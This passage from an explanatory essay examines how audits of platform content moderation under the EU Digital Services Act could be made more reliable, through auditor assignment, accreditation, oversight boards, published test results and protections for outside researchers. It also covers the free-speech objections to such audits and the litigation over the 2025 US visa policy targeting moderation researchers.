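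The regulator mostly contributed afterwards. It could compel evidence, establish what had happened, remove two people from audit work and publish a full account, though the fine came almost five years after BDO's report. If an employee of a DSA auditor invented the notes of an interview with a moderation manager, the firm might discover it, but no outside inspector would check the firm's work, and there would be no regulator of DSA audits to report to.

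An inspector could learn a lot from the file of a single DSA audit. For example, BDO concluded that X enforces its rules diligently and objectively after reading X's policies and questioning someone at the company. An inspector would ask for BDO's notes and decide whether they could support reasonable assurance. That would take days and wouldn't require repeating the audit.

### Does it matter who picks and pays?

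The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

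Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeated measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Many false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to pass a plant that should have failed, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, the central pool or the fear of a second measurement. An Italian reform comes closer to isolating the effect of assignment. Mayors used to have a say in who audited their town's finances, until a law required auditors to be drawn from a register. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities then ran larger surpluses and repaid more debt.

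Evidence also suggests that the possibility of inspection affects how auditors work. For years, some countries whose companies sold shares in the United States refused to admit inspectors from the US audit regulator. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls than auditors the inspectors couldn't reach, and warned more often that a client might not survive. This wasn't a randomised experiment, and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

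The Gujarat results apply best to the parts of a moderation audit that involve measurement, because a second auditor can repeat a measurement, just as a second engineer can repeat a smokestack reading. If an auditor relabelled 300 removals and reported that 9 percent were wrong, a second team could relabel 60 of the same posts. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether enforcement was "diligent, objective and proportionate". For most of what DSA auditors do now, a second team could only repeat an interview.

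### Accreditation and the accounting firms

Accreditation would give buyers and regulators a list of vetted firms. In certification, for example, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements, including staff competence, for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body checks the certifier, which then checks the company. Certifiers pay the modest costs of accreditation and pass them on to clients.

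A firm can be competent to audit management systems without knowing how to sample Arabic posts. A DSA accreditation scheme would need its own tests of skill, such as asking applicants to find planted errors in a set of moderation decisions. Accreditation also favours organisations that can afford the paperwork. *Who Audits the Auditors?* warns that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists, academics and community groups, who have carried out many of the best-known AI audits.

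In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) expect researchers' methods for testing algorithms to give way to accounting firms' standard procedures, or to get lost among subcontractors and tight deadlines. EY's single test report on Facebook and BDO's reading of X's website fit that prediction fairly well. An accreditation scheme built on the accountants' existing standards would entrench the problem. However, the law requires the firms to cover about 70 obligations in a year, and a university lab that is excellent at testing classifiers might do no better than the firms on the obligations that don't involve such tests.

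### A board, or auditors chosen by the regulator

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues, examined audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that demanding more audits won't be enough without institutions to support them. One such institution is an oversight board for auditors. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers audit firms, inspects the biggest every year and can bar individuals from the profession. A levy on companies and brokers funds it.

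With about two dozen DSA audits a year, a small European board could read several audit files in every round. The main difficulty is that inspectors need a standard to judge the work against. If the standard for auditing moderation stays as vague as it is now, the board will find missing signatures and unexplained sample sizes, and firms will respond with tidier files. The board would have to write rules on when an auditor must test actual moderation decisions, or have someone else write them.

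Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom control who audits a platform. Ofcom can appoint a "skilled person" to report on a service, or require the company to hire one whom Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company must cooperate and pay. Ofcom must obtain such a report before it orders a platform to use accredited detection software. British financial regulators have used a similar power over banks for more than two decades.

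The skilled person's next commission depends on satisfying the regulator, which removes the strongest reason to go easy on the platform. However, Ofcom uses the power case by case, so it doesn't replace a yearly audit, and the public may never see the report. The platform can also face high costs without having chosen the firm or negotiated the scope. The EU could get closer to the Gujarat design by assigning DSA auditors from an approved list and paying them from a common fund. The Commission already charges very large platforms an annual fee for their supervision, so it has a way to collect the money.

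The most serious objection to this remedy is political. A regulator that picks the auditor also gains influence over what the auditor looks for, and these audits concern what people may say in public. Random assignment would reduce that influence, but somebody would still have to decide which firms were on the list.

### Outsiders and published evidence

Outside auditors don't depend on the platform for fees, so protecting them avoids the conflict of interest instead of managing it. A useful rule would protect researchers who follow published safeguards from being sued or banned for sending test posts or collecting public data. A journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the US anti-hacking law "constantly hangs as a specter" over such work, even after a favourable court ruling.

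The burden on platforms would be mostly technical and legal, such as telling a researcher's accounts from a spammer's. The main objection is that nobody audits outside auditors either. An advocacy group may choose its sample to make a point, and HateAid's test, though careful, included no lawful posts. Outsiders also can't yet draw a random sample of removed posts without the Article 40 procedure. But they usually publish their methods, so critics can find flaws in their work, which readers of a DSA audit mostly can't do.

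Contracted auditors could publish more too. For each test, a report could give the number of items, how the auditor drew them, who judged them and how many failed. "We relabelled 300 removals, two people agreed on 271, and 24 were wrong" would reveal no user's private post and little that a spammer could use. The auditor already has these numbers, so publishing them would cost almost nothing. But a firm could avoid embarrassing numbers by doing fewer tests, so a duty to publish would have to come with a minimum amount of testing. Firms would also worry that each published number exposed them to lawsuits. Publication is still the cheapest remedy and probably the place to start, since every other check on auditors works better when people can see what the auditors did.

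### Could better audits mean less free speech?

Some people's main worry about moderation audits is that effective ones will push platforms to remove lawful posts. The DSA requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, which include negative effects on civic discourse and elections as well as illegal content, and lawful posts can contribute to such risks. If an auditor finds a platform's safeguards weak, the platform must act on the recommendations or justify its refusal, and it may fear a fine. It loses almost nothing by removing a doubtful post, while leaving the post up may count against it. These critics therefore expect a cautious company to remove more posts, and since no official has ordered any particular removal, the user has no order to challenge in court.

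Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee made a version of this case in a July 2025 report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat*. They cited a Commission workshop exercise that treated "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. They also argued that platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so European pressure affects what Americans can post.

The incentive they describe is real, and parts of the audit record fit it. FTI's criticisms of X, for example, mostly implied that it should detect more and be more cautious about borderline posts. An auditor who measures only the violations a platform missed will reward a platform that deletes too much.

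On the other side, the DSA lists harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks, and requires platforms to explain removals to users and let them appeal. The State Department reportedly looked for European governments using the DSA to overreach against online speech and found "no evidence" that they were. But that finding concerned governments, and platforms could remove too much without any government overreaching. Measuring wrongful removals before and after an audit would show whether this happens. DSA auditors don't have to publish a false positive rate, so neither the critics nor the defenders can show how the audits have affected lawful speech. Requiring every audit to report both wrongful removals and missed violations would address much of the objection, but not for people who think the state shouldn't supervise moderation at all.

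### The US visa policy

The US government responded to the perceived threat by using visa rules against individuals. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for "censorship of protected expression in the United States". The first targets were Brazilian judicial officials. In December the State Department told consular officers in an internal cable to check visa applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety (the industry's name for work against abuse), and to look for grounds to refuse applicants who had done such work.

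Later that month, after the EU had fined X, Rubio barred five people from the United States. They were the former European Commissioner Thierry Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and HateAid's two leaders. Ahmed was already living in the country as a permanent resident.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, sued in March 2026. Some members had narrowed their research, stopped speaking in public or withheld contributions from its reports, and the coalition had suspended its in-person events in the United States. The government replied that the policy targeted helping foreign governments censor, which it called conduct rather than speech, and that courts owe the executive deference on immigration. The government's lawyer told the court that someone with no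 link to a foreign government who merely argued for moderation "has nothing to fear from this policy". The coalition's lawyers denied that the five had been working for foreign governments, according to PolitiFact.

On 14 July, in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026), the US District Court for the District of Columbia suspended the policy while the case continues. It found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by discriminating between viewpoints, because a foreigner who calls for less moderation has no comparable reason to worry. The government hadn't linked any of the private researchers and campaigners to the use of a foreign state's power. Its public reasons for acting against the five included a report on hate speech, ratings of news sites and a petition for researchers' access to platform data. The court treated all of these as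 familiar kinds of protected expression.

The court agreed with the government that protecting Americans from foreign officials who use state power to suppress their speech is a legitimate aim, and the judge called the action against Breton "at most a closer case". The ruling is a prediction about who will win, not a final judgment, and it doesn't decide whether any of the five may enter or stay in the country.

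Critics of the policy object to calling this work "censorship". Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban 'Censors' From Entering The US* (2026) points out that the policy could exclude a European whose job was keeping child sexual abuse material off the internet. *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers*, by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the coalition, describes the policy as the latest step in a campaign to recast research as censorship. A supporter of the policy could answer that some of these groups go beyond research by pressing advertisers and platforms to act against particular speakers. The court said that this is also advocacy, and that the government may not penalise one side of the debate for it.

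The parties then disputed the suspension's scope. On 4 November the court granted the coalition's request to clarify that the suspension covers another paragraph of the policy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's docket for *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*. For now, foreign researchers who test American platforms have some protection from the policy, but they could lose it if the government wins the case or an appeal.
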